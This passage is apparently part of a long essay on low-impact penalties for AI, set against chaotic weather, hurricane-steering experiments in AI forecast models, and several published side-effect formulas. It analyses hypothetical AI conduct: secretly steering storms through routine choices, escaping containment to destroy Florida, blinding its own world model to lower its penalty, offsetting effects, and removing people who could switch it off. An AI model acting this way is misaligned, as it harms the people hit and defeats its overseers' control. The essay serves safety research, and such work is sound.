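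Huang and colleagues also report tests on two other kinds of weather. In one, pushes made the worst cold of the 2021 Texas freeze about 10°C milder. In the other, they cut the moisture carried by an atmospheric river, a long band of wet air, by about 5%.

None of these pushes is small by human standards. Each circle in the Caribbean test covers about 280,000 square kilometres, more than the area of the United Kingdom, whereas real seeding campaigns cover 1,000 to 10,000. Huang and colleagues say control needs less than 2% of a system's energy, a figure that comes from Lorenz's toy models. Huang describes the Sandy results as a theoretical study of sensitivity and suggests that repeated smaller pushes might add up to the same effect, though nobody has yet shown this.

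Aurora is also a questionable stand-in for the atmosphere. It does not enforce physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and its training data included the weather of 2012. Some AI weather models leave out the rapid early growth of tiny differences. If Aurora does too, it probably understates how much a small act changes the later weather and overstates how well anyone could control the result, since unseen errors would spoil the plan sooner in the real atmosphere. In a separate test, Huang (2026) found Aurora useful for forecasting extreme events about seven to ten days ahead, so the week-long Sandy experiment was close to its limit.

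A push that works in a model might even do so by exploiting the model's flaws. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) showed that carefully chosen changes to the input data could make an AI model predict extreme weather that was not coming, or miss extreme weather that was. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, because fast-growing disturbances found with an AI model also changed the tracks of cyclones in a conventional physics-based model.

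### Turning Fiona into Sandy

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of chosen and random disturbances. A gray swan is an extreme event that is plausible but has never happened. Hakim and Agrawal wanted to produce examples for emergency planners and insurers, not to control real weather. They took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Nova Scotia in September 2022, and looked for a slightly different starting state from which it would hit the US coast as Hurricane Sandy did.

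Their method was gradient descent, the technique that Vonich and Hakim used to fit a month of past weather. This time the target was weather that never occurred. The computer ran two-day forecasts in NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a neural network, and over 1,000 rounds it adjusted the starting state to reduce the total

J = (h − g)² + αC + βN

Here h is the forecast height of a pressure surface at a point near Sandy's landfall, and g is a very low target value. The height falls as a storm there deepens. C measures how far the starting temperatures differ from the real ones, and N measures sudden jumps in the first hour, a sign of unphysical noise. The weights α and β set how much C and N count.

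The first 100 or 200 rounds moved the storm from Nova Scotia to the target, and the rest made it stronger. In the finished forecast, Fiona turned sharply west and reached the target with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this Fiona was stronger than Sandy, whose minimum was 940 hPa. In the control run, which began from the unaltered starting state, the storm was near Nova Scotia at that time with a pressure of 976 hPa.

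Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane. The search slightly weakened a trough (a dip in the jet stream) west of the hurricane and shifted it further west. The hurricane and the trough then circled each other and merged. When Hakim and Agrawal kept only the changes outside the hurricane, they got a similar but weaker result, at 954 hPa. Keeping only the changes to the hurricane delayed it but left its path much the same.

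The term αC resembles a side-effect penalty, except that it applies to the size of the push and not to its consequences. Penalizing the push weakened the storm but did not stop the search from creating one. With no penalty, the pressure fell to 896 hPa. Multiplying α by five still gave a storm about as strong as Sandy, and multiplying it by ten gave one of 950 hPa.

Hakim and Agrawal then ran 1,000 forecasts from randomly altered starting temperatures. None came close to the target storm in position or strength. The random changes mostly moved Fiona a little forwards or backwards along its usual path.

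The two kinds of disturbance were only roughly equal in size. The random ones altered only temperature, and Hakim and Agrawal matched their average size to that of the chosen changes over just one part of the Atlantic. A mismatch in size is unlikely to explain such a large difference in results, though. After a thousand failures, the probability that such a random change would produce the outcome is probably below about 0.3%, but it may not be zero.

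Geometry explains much of the advantage of a chosen push over a random one. The starting state is a list of n numbers, so a small change to it has a direction in a space of n dimensions. For any outcome, one direction is the most effective, and a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length along that direction. If n is 10,000, the best push does about 100 times as much towards the outcome as a typical random one of the same length. This calculation holds only while the effects are proportional to the push, and the Fiona search went beyond that, but it shows why most random pushes do little towards a particular outcome. It may also explain why Huang's chosen sites did only 3.7 times as well as random ones. Huang had much less to choose, because the form of the push was fixed and only its three locations in one sea could vary.

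The result held up in the tests Hakim and Agrawal could run. Higher-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, starting from the same altered state, produced storms of 927 and 929 hPa in almost the same place. Four other hurricanes also became Sandy-like storms, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa. But they ran the search in a model with grid points about 300 km apart, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment in a detailed physics-based model. The air in the altered trough was also about as cold as any that weather balloons have recorded there at that time of year.

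Even if the simulation is right, people have no way to make the changes. The search adjusted temperatures and winds over a vast region at a single moment. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) points out that people can apply only very local, small and intermittent forces to the atmosphere.

### Influence and steering

All 1,000 random disturbances influenced Fiona, in the sense that they changed the later weather. Any act that disturbs the air enough to outlast friction has this kind of influence, whether or not anyone can trace it. Steering means choosing an act because of the chaotic effect one expects it to have. However much an agent disturbs the air, it can steer only if it has at least two possible acts, a forecast good enough to tell their effects apart, and a reason to prefer one result.

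Steering a hurricane need not look unusual. If the AI in the data centre could foresee where each pump schedule would send a hurricane, it could steer the hurricane just by picking a schedule, without causing any disturbance beyond those its work involves.

How much it could achieve depends on how many schedules it can compare. Suppose that a blind choice would send the hurricane to a certain port with probability p, and that the AI has N schedules whose effects on the storm are independent. The chance that at least one of them hits the port is

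1 − (1 − p)^N

Ten yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 schedules. If p is one in a hundred, at least one schedule will almost certainly lead to a hit on the port. If p is one in a million, the chance is only about 0.1%. Ten more decisions would raise it to about 65%, but the AI would then have to compare about a million forecasts.

Choosing among everyday actions could plausibly determine which of several likely places a storm hits, but turning Hurricane Fiona into Sandy would probably take a specially designed push. Both would need much finer measurements than people have now, and neither would work beyond the intrinsic limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

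## What happens to a belief-based penalty as the predictor improves?

A belief-based penalty measures how much an act changes the probabilities that some forecaster assigns to outcomes, not how much it changes the outcomes themselves. It is the obvious remedy when every act affects the weather equally. Switching on a fan changes next month's storms, but it doesn't change anyone's forecast of them, so the penalty is close to zero.

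A belief-based penalty relies on the forecaster's ignorance to keep the penalty for harmless acts low. If the probabilities come from the AI's own forecasts, that penalty rises as the forecasts improve, and can eventually match the penalty for a deliberate attack. How far it rises depends on the source of the uncertainty, because a better forecaster can fill in missing information but can't foresee true randomness.

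### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein gave the penalty its best-known form, under the heading "twenty billion questions". The designer first lists variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein expected to need millions of variables, if not billions. The list groups the possible futures into cells, one for each combination of values.

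Let X mean that the start signal gets through and the AI runs, and let ¬X mean that something blocks the signal. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

P stands for the AI's own probabilities. For each cell, the AI estimates how likely that cell is if the AI runs and how likely it is if the AI doesn't. R is the largest gap between the two estimates for any cell, so it lies between 0 and 1.

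The variables work as tripwires, so they can describe things nobody needs to care about, such as Io. An AI that took over the world's resources would disturb some of them, and would have to hold all the rest steady to escape notice. The variables don't need careful definitions either. The Shanghai numbers could be defined as the signal on a certain wire, even though that wire would carry something else if the exchange disappeared. The designer has to leave out anything tied directly to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use, but can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the usual variation.

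Armstrong had proposed an earlier version online in 2012. He argued there that one changed variable should be enough to trigger the penalty, just as a guard should not relax if even one camera shows an intruder. He also wanted the penalty to use the largest gap over time, so that the AI could not avoid it by taking over the world and then restoring the variables.

Taken literally, the formula can barely penalize a huge change if the AI is uncertain about many other things. Suppose the AI is completely unsure about 30 independent yes-or-no variables. Their combinations form about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If an act now changes a 31st variable from certain peace to certain war, no single cell's probability changes by more than about one in a billion, so the penalty for the war is almost zero. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the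 maximum, and a natural fix is to compare groups of cells, such as all the worlds with a war in them. R then becomes the largest change in the probability of any event that the variables can describe.

### Subtract two estimates, don't estimate the difference

In the 2012 proposal, Armstrong warned that the AI should estimate the probability of an outcome with X, estimate it again with ¬X, and only then subtract. If it estimates the difference directly, chaos brings back the original problem.

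Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten ports, and the AI knows that its act will reshuffle the weather but has no idea how. Each port's chance of being hit is one in ten with or without the act, so a penalty based on the difference between those probabilities is zero. But the chance that the act changes which port is hit is nine in ten, because two independent draws from ten ports match only one time in ten. A penalty based on that chance would treat an unpredictable change in the hurricane's path as almost as serious as a deliberate one.

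The mistake is easy to make. When Naiff and Goel restate the penalty, one form they suggest is

D = E[ max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)| ]

where φᵢ(s) is the value of variable i after the act and φᵢ(b) is its value on the baseline. This takes the difference between two worlds first and averages afterwards, which is the order Armstrong warned against. In the port example it gives 0.9. If the AI treats the two worlds as independent draws, it gives 0.9 even for doing nothing.

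Armstrong and Levinstein's paper contains another measure with the same weakness. It measures how far the AI expects the probabilities of an ideal reasoner, with unlimited computing power, to differ between X and ¬X. Even if the AI doesn't know where the hurricane will go, it may well know that an ideal reasoner would. They accept that such a reasoner, given all the later evidence, might always detect that the AI had run. As a fallback, they propose measuring how much of that evidence the reasoner would need before the odds reached ten to one.

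### A hurricane on a circle

A toy model shows exactly how the penalty depends on the forecaster's information. The weather is a point on a circle of circumference 1, and its position is its distance forward from a fixed mark. Each step doubles that distance and drops any whole turns, so a point at 0.3 moves to 0.6 and then to 0.2. A hurricane happens at any step when the point is between 0.5 and 1. Before the first step, the AI can push the point forward by up to 10⁻⁶.

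A human forecaster knows the starting point to within 10⁻³, meaning that it lies somewhere in an interval of that length, with every position equally likely. The push slides this interval along by at most a thousandth of its length, so the old and new intervals almost entirely overlap. For any later event, the probability can therefore change by at most

10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³ = 0.001

The doubling does not make this larger, because a hurricane at step 25, for example, corresponds to a fixed set of starting points. The push may well cause that hurricane, but the human gave it an even chance before the push and still does afterwards.

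Now take an AI that knows the starting point to within 10⁻⁹. After n steps, its interval has grown to 2ⁿ × 10⁻⁹, and the push can move the interval by up to 2ⁿ × 10⁻⁶. To decide whether a hurricane happens, the AI must be able to fit the whole interval into whichever half of the circle it wants. That sets two conditions:

2ⁿ × 10⁻⁹ ≤ 0.5

2ⁿ × 10⁻⁶ ≥ 0.5 + 2ⁿ × 10⁻⁹

The interval is short enough to fit up to step 28, and the push is strong enough from step 19, so the AI can guarantee or prevent a hurricane at any one step from 19 to 28. It can also set the outcomes at all nine steps from 20 to 28 at once, in any of the 512 possible patterns, because the outcome at each step is determined by the next binary digit of the starting point, and the push can change all nine of those digits.

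| Forecaster's error at the start | Random noise after the push | Most that the push can change any probability | Steps at which the push can decide the hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | none | 0.001 | none |
| 10⁻⁵ | none | 0.1 | none |
| 10⁻⁷ | none | 1 | 20 to 22 |
| 10⁻⁹ | none | 1 | 19 to 28 |
| 10⁻¹² | none | 1 | 19 to 38 |
| zero | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | none |

Suppose the AI has no interest in hurricanes and pushes by 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ to cool its building. With the human's knowledge, R is at most 0.0007. With an error of 10⁻⁹, R is 1, because a push of that size always changes at least one of the nine steps from 20 to 28 and the AI can predict the change. If the AI instead chooses a push to cause a hurricane at step 25, R is still at most 1. Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because either push typically changes about half of the nine steps.

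The penalty catches steering by the AI itself, because an AI can't aim a hurricane without believing that its act changes the chance of the hurricane, and R measures that belief. The penalty errs only by penalizing too heavily the effects that the AI foresees but did not choose its act to produce.

Armstrong and Levinstein come close to admitting this when they write in a footnote that "the AI's limitations make this approach easier". If the AI has trouble predicting an outcome, its two probabilities will probably be close together. They thought this would help to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. In the circle model it does, as long as the forecaster is poor. With an error of 10⁻³, small pushes score almost nothing, and to be sure of causing a hurricane, an AI would have to do something far bigger, which R would register. With an error of 10⁻⁹, the AI can aim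 for a hurricane with a small push, so the penalty no longer separates the two kinds of effect.

### A weight that stops working

Suppose a designer tests an early version of the AI, with an error of 10⁻³, and sets the weight μ at 100. Cooling the building earns a task score of 0.9 and loses at most 0.1 to the penalty, so the AI does it. A plan with a 50% chance of blacking out a city that would otherwise have kept its power loses 50, so the AI rejects it. The penalty seems to work well.

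Then the AI's error falls to 10⁻⁹. Cooling now incurs a penalty of 100, so the AI does nothing. To get any cooling done, the designer has to cut μ below 0.9, but then a plan that is certain to black out the city also incurs a penalty of less than 0.9. If blacking out the city makes cooling slightly easier, the AI will do it. Arbital described the same problem for penalties on physical change, where every act already has the maximum penalty. The belief-based penalty only postpones the problem until the predictor is good enough.

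Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the same dilemma for penalties in general. They expect penalties to push an AI more strongly towards inaction if it predicts in detail, for instance with a powerful physics engine. They also reject keeping the AI a poor predictor, because it has to predict the consequences of its acts to avoid side effects. That seems right, since an AI would need to foresee that an act would cause a blackout to choose a different act for that reason.

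Coarser variables do not reliably help, as the data-centre example showed. Lindner and colleagues add that a more advanced AI might replace the designer's description of the world with one that predicts better, so the designer would no longer control how coarse the description is.

Armstrong's own suggestion in 2012 was to pick variables that the AI could not predict. For example, an AI might predict how the Dow Jones average would respond to news of its success, but perhaps not how volatile the index would be. In the circle model, this means monitoring only the hurricanes after step 28. This works only until the AI improves, because every thousandfold cut in its error lets it predict about ten more steps.

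Naiff and Goel warn that a penalty calculated from the AI's world model gives the AI a reason to alter that model until it "believes" its impact is low. On the circle, the AI could cut R from 1 to 0.001 without falsifying anything, just by leaving its best instruments switched off. It would at least lose the ability to steer hurricanes, but the same incentive would discourage it from checking whether anyone was standing behind a door before opening it. Naiff and Goel found very little research on either this problem or how a penalty should respond when the model improves.

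### Noise that nobody can predict

So far the only uncertainty has been missing information. Suppose instead that, just after the push, something truly random moves the point by an amount between 0 and 10⁻⁴, with every amount equally likely. Even a forecaster that knew the starting point perfectly would now have an interval of length 10⁻⁴ to deal with. The push slides it by at most 10⁻⁶, so no probability can change by more than

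10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴ = 0.01

A better forecaster cannot raise this figure. The protection is even stronger for later hurricanes, and it covers pushes of any size. By step 20 the noise has stretched more than 100 times round the circle, and the chance of a hurricane is so close to one half that no push could change it by more than half a percentage point.

If the noise comes before the push, the AI may be able to measure it and allow for it. If the noise comes at step ten, the push has already grown to about ten times its original size, and an AI with an error of 10⁻⁹ can still decide whether a hurricane occurs at any one step from 20 to 22.

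Lindner and colleagues suggest a penalty that would compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the AI's actions, averaging over every disturbance that doesn't come from the AI. As of 2021, they knew of no implementation. Averaging over truly random disturbances discards no information, but if the AI can predict the disturbances, averaging replaces its forecast with a less informed one.

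### The sneeze and the hurricane

Armstrong's 2012 proposal set off an argument about whether chaotic effects cancel out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that the AI would use nanotechnology on a huge scale to undo its butterfly effects and force the world back onto its baseline. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that moving electrons inside a computer hardly changes those. When plenty of randomness enters a chaotic system, the outcomes settle into a distribution that one small act doesn't disturb. Christiano compared this to tomorrow's coin toss. Nothing one does today noticeably changes the odds, even for someone who knows everything.

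Yudkowsky answered with a story in which someone asks an AI whether a certain program will ever stop running. The AI says yes, and reading the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, escapes its containment and destroys Florida, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can.

Christiano replied by imagining that the hurricane happens if an odd number of a million small events occur, including the sneeze. If even one of the others is truly random, like a fair coin toss, the hurricane has a 50% chance with or without the sneeze. A commenter called wedrifid objected that this "background probability" exists only because the forecaster is ignorant, and that a forecaster with some information about each of the other events would learn something from the sneeze.

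The arithmetic supports both of them. Suppose the forecaster has a probability p of being wrong about each of the other 999,999 events, independently. The sneeze then changes the hurricane's probability by

(1 − 2p)^999,999

This change is above zero whenever p is below one half, as wedrifid said. But if the forecaster is 99% sure of each event, the change is less than 10^-8,700, which is Christiano's point. It becomes noticeable only when the forecaster is almost perfect. With one error per million events, the sneeze changes the probability by about 14 percentage points, and with one per ten million, by about 82.

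The same disagreement came up in *Does butterfly affect?*, an online essay by a complexity science researcher. It argues that a butterfly doesn't cause a hurricane in any useful sense, because constant background noise swamps the effect of a single wing-flap. One reader replied that "noise" is just a name for small effects that the forecaster can't or doesn't calculate. A sufficiently advanced weather predictor could detect that the wing-flap mattered, although it would also have to track every other wing-flap on Earth.

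On the circle, each side is describing a different row of the table. If the noise is only ignorance, a better forecaster can shrink it and see the effects of small acts. If the noise is true randomness that is larger than the push and arrives straight after it, no forecaster can see those effects. The real atmosphere contains both kinds of noise, and the true randomness takes perhaps two or three weeks to spread to the largest weather patterns. Christiano is therefore right about next season's storms, and probably right about electrons in a computer at any forecast range, since they affect the air so slightly. His argument doesn't cover the effect of a data centre's heat on next week's storms, if the AI can measure the air well enough.

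Next, wedrifid offered an example that doesn't involve chaos. Somebody again asks whether a program will stop, but this time the answer proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI can foresee that the world will go one of several very different ways, none of which counts as leaving things unchanged. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show that the answer was important. Yudkowsky agreed that one such predictable chain was enough to revive the problem, though he would have used a simpler one, in which the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner.

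They are right, and the penalty's design strengthens their case. R is a maximum, so one foreseen change is enough to push it to 1. The list's length is meant to make the penalty hard to evade, but it also gives harmless acts more chances to trigger it. If an ordinary act had only a one-in-a-billion chance of foreseeably changing each variable, a list of 20 billion variables would still contain about 20 foreseeable changes.

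Armstrong answered that an AI able to untangle the butterfly effect would output nothing rather than destroy Florida. Christiano added that silence should carry no penalty if people can't distinguish it from a blocked signal and so react to both the same way. An AI that foresaw the sneeze would therefore refuse to answer, which makes it useless but not dangerous. The AI in Yudkowsky's story would destroy Florida only if it discovered the effect after answering and could still act. That is quite plausible for weather, because forecasts of a storm improve as it gets closer. The AI could answer when R was near zero and find out a week later that Florida would be spared.

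Christiano proposed counting only effects outside the box within the next hour, too short a time for a few stray electrons to lead to a hurricane, and burning everything in the box except the answer before the hour was up. Yudkowsky asked whether the penalty still contributed anything, or whether the safety now came entirely from using an AI that cared about nothing beyond the next hour, gave a short answer and was then destroyed. Christiano conceded that the penalty was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box. He was more sceptical than Armstrong that anyone could define low impact for an AI that has to do work in the world.

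## How do the published penalties handle effects that only the AI foresees?

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty tracks facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published three penalties that track abilities instead. Under these penalties, a broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it afterwards.

The papers that introduced these penalties tested them in small grid-based computer games without weather and don't discuss chaos, so the only way to find out how the penalties treat foreseen hurricanes is to work through the formulas. If the AI foresees every storm, none of the three penalties is reliably larger for aiming hurricanes than for cooling its building normally, and one can be smaller.

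### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how easily an AI can get from one state of the world to another. If the quickest route from x to y takes N steps, then

reach(x, y) = γ^N

where γ is 1 or slightly less. When γ is 1, a state scores 1 if the AI can ever get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

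d = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(a, s), 0)

Here a is the state after the AI's act and b is the baseline state. The "max" means only losses count. At each step, the AI receives its task reward minus μd.

Relative reachability averages over many states to make the penalty sensitive to the amount of damage. An older penalty measured only whether the AI could get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase incurred the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two in a game where a robot must push a box out of its way. The shortest route jams the box in a corner permanently, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe route to 1 for the safe one, the older penalty scored 0 and relative reachability scored nearly 1.

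Two other games tested the baseline. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the robot took the sushi off the belt to keep things as they were. In the other, the robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. When the baseline was the world in which the robot never acted, and the penalty was a version with γ below 1, the robot lifted the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Taking further action to cancel an earlier effect is called offsetting.

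To apply the formula to hurricanes, imagine a coast with two towns, A and B. Each is either standing or in ruins, so there are four possible states. The AI could ruin a standing town at any time but could never rebuild one. The AI foresees that a hurricane will ruin A if the AI does nothing, and B if the AI cools its data centre normally. It could also aim hurricanes at both towns.

Once the storms have passed, doing nothing leaves two states reachable, one where only B stands and one where both towns are in ruins. Normal cooling makes the first unreachable, so it loses one state out of four and scores 0.25. It also makes a state reachable where only A stands, but the penalty doesn't count gains. Aiming at both towns loses the same single state and also scores 0.25. The penalty is therefore the same for ruining B instead of A as for ruining both.

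Adding more towns makes things worse. Every town that would have stood on the baseline, but is now in ruins, halves the number of baseline states still within reach. If there are m such towns, the penalty as a share of its maximum is

1 − 2^(−m)

The penalty is 50% of its maximum for affecting one town and 99.9% for affecting ten. If a few years of ordinary cooling foreseeably moves storms from ten towns to ten others, the AI receives almost the full penalty. The penalty for wrecking a hundred towns would be hardly any larger.

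Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback. That might distinguish a ruined city from a storm over empty land. But it brings back much of the work of specifying what people value, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases its penalty on the AI's ability to pursue different goals rather than reach different states. It assumes that a designer will often specify the wrong task and want to correct it later. An AI that can still pursue many different goals can probably still pursue the right one, even if nobody yet knows what that is.

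The designer gives the AI a list of extra goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best score the AI could get on goal i if it takes act a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty is

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ is the weight. The baseline is stepwise inaction, which means that the AI compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. Gains in ability count as much as losses, partly so that the AI has less reason to resist being switched off.

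The goals can be generated at random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. They tried several versions of the penalty in five games, each with a different thing the robot should avoid: jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

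| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Baseline: the AI never acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Baseline: the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Only losses count | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, 2018 version | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
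| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The 2018 version of relative reachability used the baseline in which the AI never acted. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five games if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues added a stepwise baseline in a later revision.

Turner and others then extended the method to SafeLife, a much larger game. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later adapted the formula to language-model agents by replacing the extra goals with scores from weaker models. In one text adventure, this cut the agent's rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to as little as 6.2%, depending on how strict the target was.

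In the two-town example, suppose the extra goals are to reach each of the four states. Dividing the total penalty by four makes it comparable with relative reachability. Normal cooling makes one goal impossible and another possible, so its penalty is 0.50. Aiming hurricanes at both towns makes one goal impossible and none possible, so its penalty is 0.25, half that of normal cooling.

### The future-task penalty

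*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) presents a third design. People may give the AI another job afterwards, so the design rewards it for leaving the world in a state where it could still do such jobs.

For each possible future task i, the AI imagines two agents setting out to do it. One starts from the world as the AI has left it and needs nᵢ steps. The other starts from the world in which the AI has done nothing since the beginning, and needs n′ᵢ steps. The AI's extra reward is

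β × D × Σ F(i) γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

where β is the weight and F(i) is the probability of task i. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Because the slower agent sets the reward, the AI loses by making a future task harder but gains nothing by making it easier.

In the sushi game, the robot took the food every time without the second agent, since a later task might involve it, but left the food alone when the second agent was included. In a harder game, a robot collects coins among boxes that it can jam against walls. With two boxes, the robot caused two side effects per game without the extra reward and none with the exact version of it. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory, but a neural network that approximated it averaged about one side effect per game, compared with three without the extra reward.

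If nothing is random, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The weather isn't random to an AI that foresees every storm, so normal cooling and the attack on both towns again score the same.

When outcomes are uncertain, Krakovna and colleagues wanted to compare the AI's act with what would otherwise have happened given the same luck. This conflicts with the best treatment of weather. In their example, a person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The AI should leave the person alone in that one case and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other nine. An average over all ten cases can't make this distinction. However, they saw no clear way to compare outcomes under the same luck outside a simulation.

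In the weather example, a comparison that holds luck fixed counts every rerouted storm in full. Armstrong warned against this mistake when he told designers to subtract two probability estimates instead of estimating the difference. Holding luck fixed is right for the vase, but the weather example requires averaging over it. An AI that foresees every storm already knows how chance events will turn out, so both comparisons give it the same answer.

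### Letting gains cancel losses

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem such penalties are trying to solve. They imagined an AI that doesn't know its true goal, and a designer who reveals it with probability p at each step. Until then, the best policy maximizes

expected task reward − (p / (1 − p)) × (V₀ − V)

V is the average best score the AI could still achieve across all the goals the designer might reveal. V₀ is what that average would be if the AI had done nothing from the start. If the designer takes ten steps on average to reveal the goal, p is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11.

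Here a gain in one ability makes up for a loss in another, which changes the results for the two towns.

| What the AI does | Towns left standing | Losses only (relative reachability, future tasks) | Losses plus gains (attainable utility) | Losses minus gains (2022 formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cools normally | A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Aims hurricanes at both towns | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
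| Stops every hurricane | A and B | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Only the last column matches what most people would say about normal cooling and the attack. It penalizes extra destruction, but a random reshuffle of storms adds no penalty on average.

But the last column also gives the AI a bonus for stopping every hurricane. V₀ is the same whatever the AI does, so subtracting it doesn't change which act is best. Nothing then discourages the AI from changing the natural course of events, and it has the same reason to control the weather as the robot had to take the sushi. Turner and colleagues warn that an AI that maximizes its own abilities may stop people from correcting it.

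In Filan's hurricane case, the 2022 formula penalizes the attack on industry only if the possible goals depend more on factories than on the empty land the storms would otherwise have hit. If the AI chose the normal way of cooling its building because it wanted B in ruins, it would get the same scores as in the second row, since all these formulas compare outcomes regardless of why the AI chose the act.

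### Does a distant city change what the AI can do?

Turner answered the butterfly objection in the online discussion where Filan traced the effects of a computer's heat. He argued that impact is a change in what agents can achieve. He thought that separate "effects" were a loose human way of dividing up the world, and that designers should stop asking about butterfly effects. He then asked Filan what attainable utility preservation would do in chaotic weather if the only extra goal was for the AI to stay switched on.

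With that goal, the penalty does let the AI work. Cooling a building reroutes many storms, but hardly any of them affect whether the AI keeps running, so the penalty is close to zero. But a hurricane that ruins a distant city doesn't affect this either, so the penalty could easily miss it. An attack on all the industrial nations probably would affect it, since the AI needs their electricity and spare parts. If the attack also removed the people who might switch the AI off, the penalty would count that too, because it covers gains in the AI's ability as well as losses.

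Filan replied that the list of goals acts as a description of the world, and that if this description differs too much from the one people care about, the penalty will either forbid every useful act or miss serious harm. Turner asked for a central example, and Filan didn't have one.

Suppose the AI has 30 extra goals, all fully achievable, and only one of them needs the distant city. Ruining the city makes that goal unachievable, which reduces the total by one part in 30. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the penalty is about 0.02. Aiming the hurricanes gained the AI 0.05 in the earlier example with invented scores, so it would still attack. The designer could add more goals that depend on the city, but the AI would then receive the same larger penalty whenever ordinary cooling happened to send a storm there.

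A second weakness gets worse as the AI becomes more powerful. Naiff and Goel point out that a very powerful agent can make drastic changes and still be able to achieve its goals, because it has so many ways to achieve them. An AI that could rebuild a city in a week would lose very little ability by ruining the city.

Foresight has a similar effect. In the circle model, an AI that knows the starting point to within 10⁻⁹ can decide whether a hurricane comes at step 25 with a push of at most 10⁻⁶. Suppose that this hurricane would ruin a port, and that the AI can make a push before every step. If it waits k steps, its push has k fewer doublings in which to grow. It can still be sure of deciding the outcome if

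2^(25−k) × 10⁻⁶ ≥ 0.5 + 2^25 × 10⁻⁹

This holds for k up to 5. Whatever the AI does before the first step, it can still save the port up to five steps later. The goal "keep the port standing" is therefore fully achievable after any first push, including one that aims the hurricane at the port, so the penalty for that push is zero. The AI then does nothing, which also incurs no penalty, and the hurricane ruins the port.

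Turner and colleagues proposed inaction rollouts to handle delayed effects. The AI imagines taking the act and then doing nothing for some time, and compares its abilities at the end of that period with those it would have had without the act. If the period runs past step 25, the port is in ruins and the AI is penalized. But the AI would receive the same penalty if it made the push only to cool its building, while foreseeing the same result. Changing the length of the rollout can't separate the two pushes, because the penalty catches both if the rollout is long enough and neither if it is too short.

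### When the baseline is a world without the AI

If the baseline is the world in which the AI never acted, foreseen differences accumulate. Relative reachability penalizes the AI for a difference at every step for as long as it lasts. If the AI discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.996 per step, as in the 2019 experiments, the total penalty for a permanent difference is 250 times the penalty for one that lasts a single step, so the AI has a strong reason to cancel the permanent difference.

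An AI that cancels a disturbance in the air early might do no harm, because people would get the weather they would have had anyway. But the disturbance keeps growing, and in the circle model, an AI that waits ten steps needs a push about 1,000 times larger. After that, it can't restore the original weather and can only imitate its effects, as in Yudkowsky's story of an AI that destroys Florida because a sneeze prevented a hurricane.

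People sometimes want an AI to offset its effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so the robot should close the door. They propose that an AI should undo effects that are not part of its task, such as the open door, and keep those that are, such as the rescue of a vase when that was the task.

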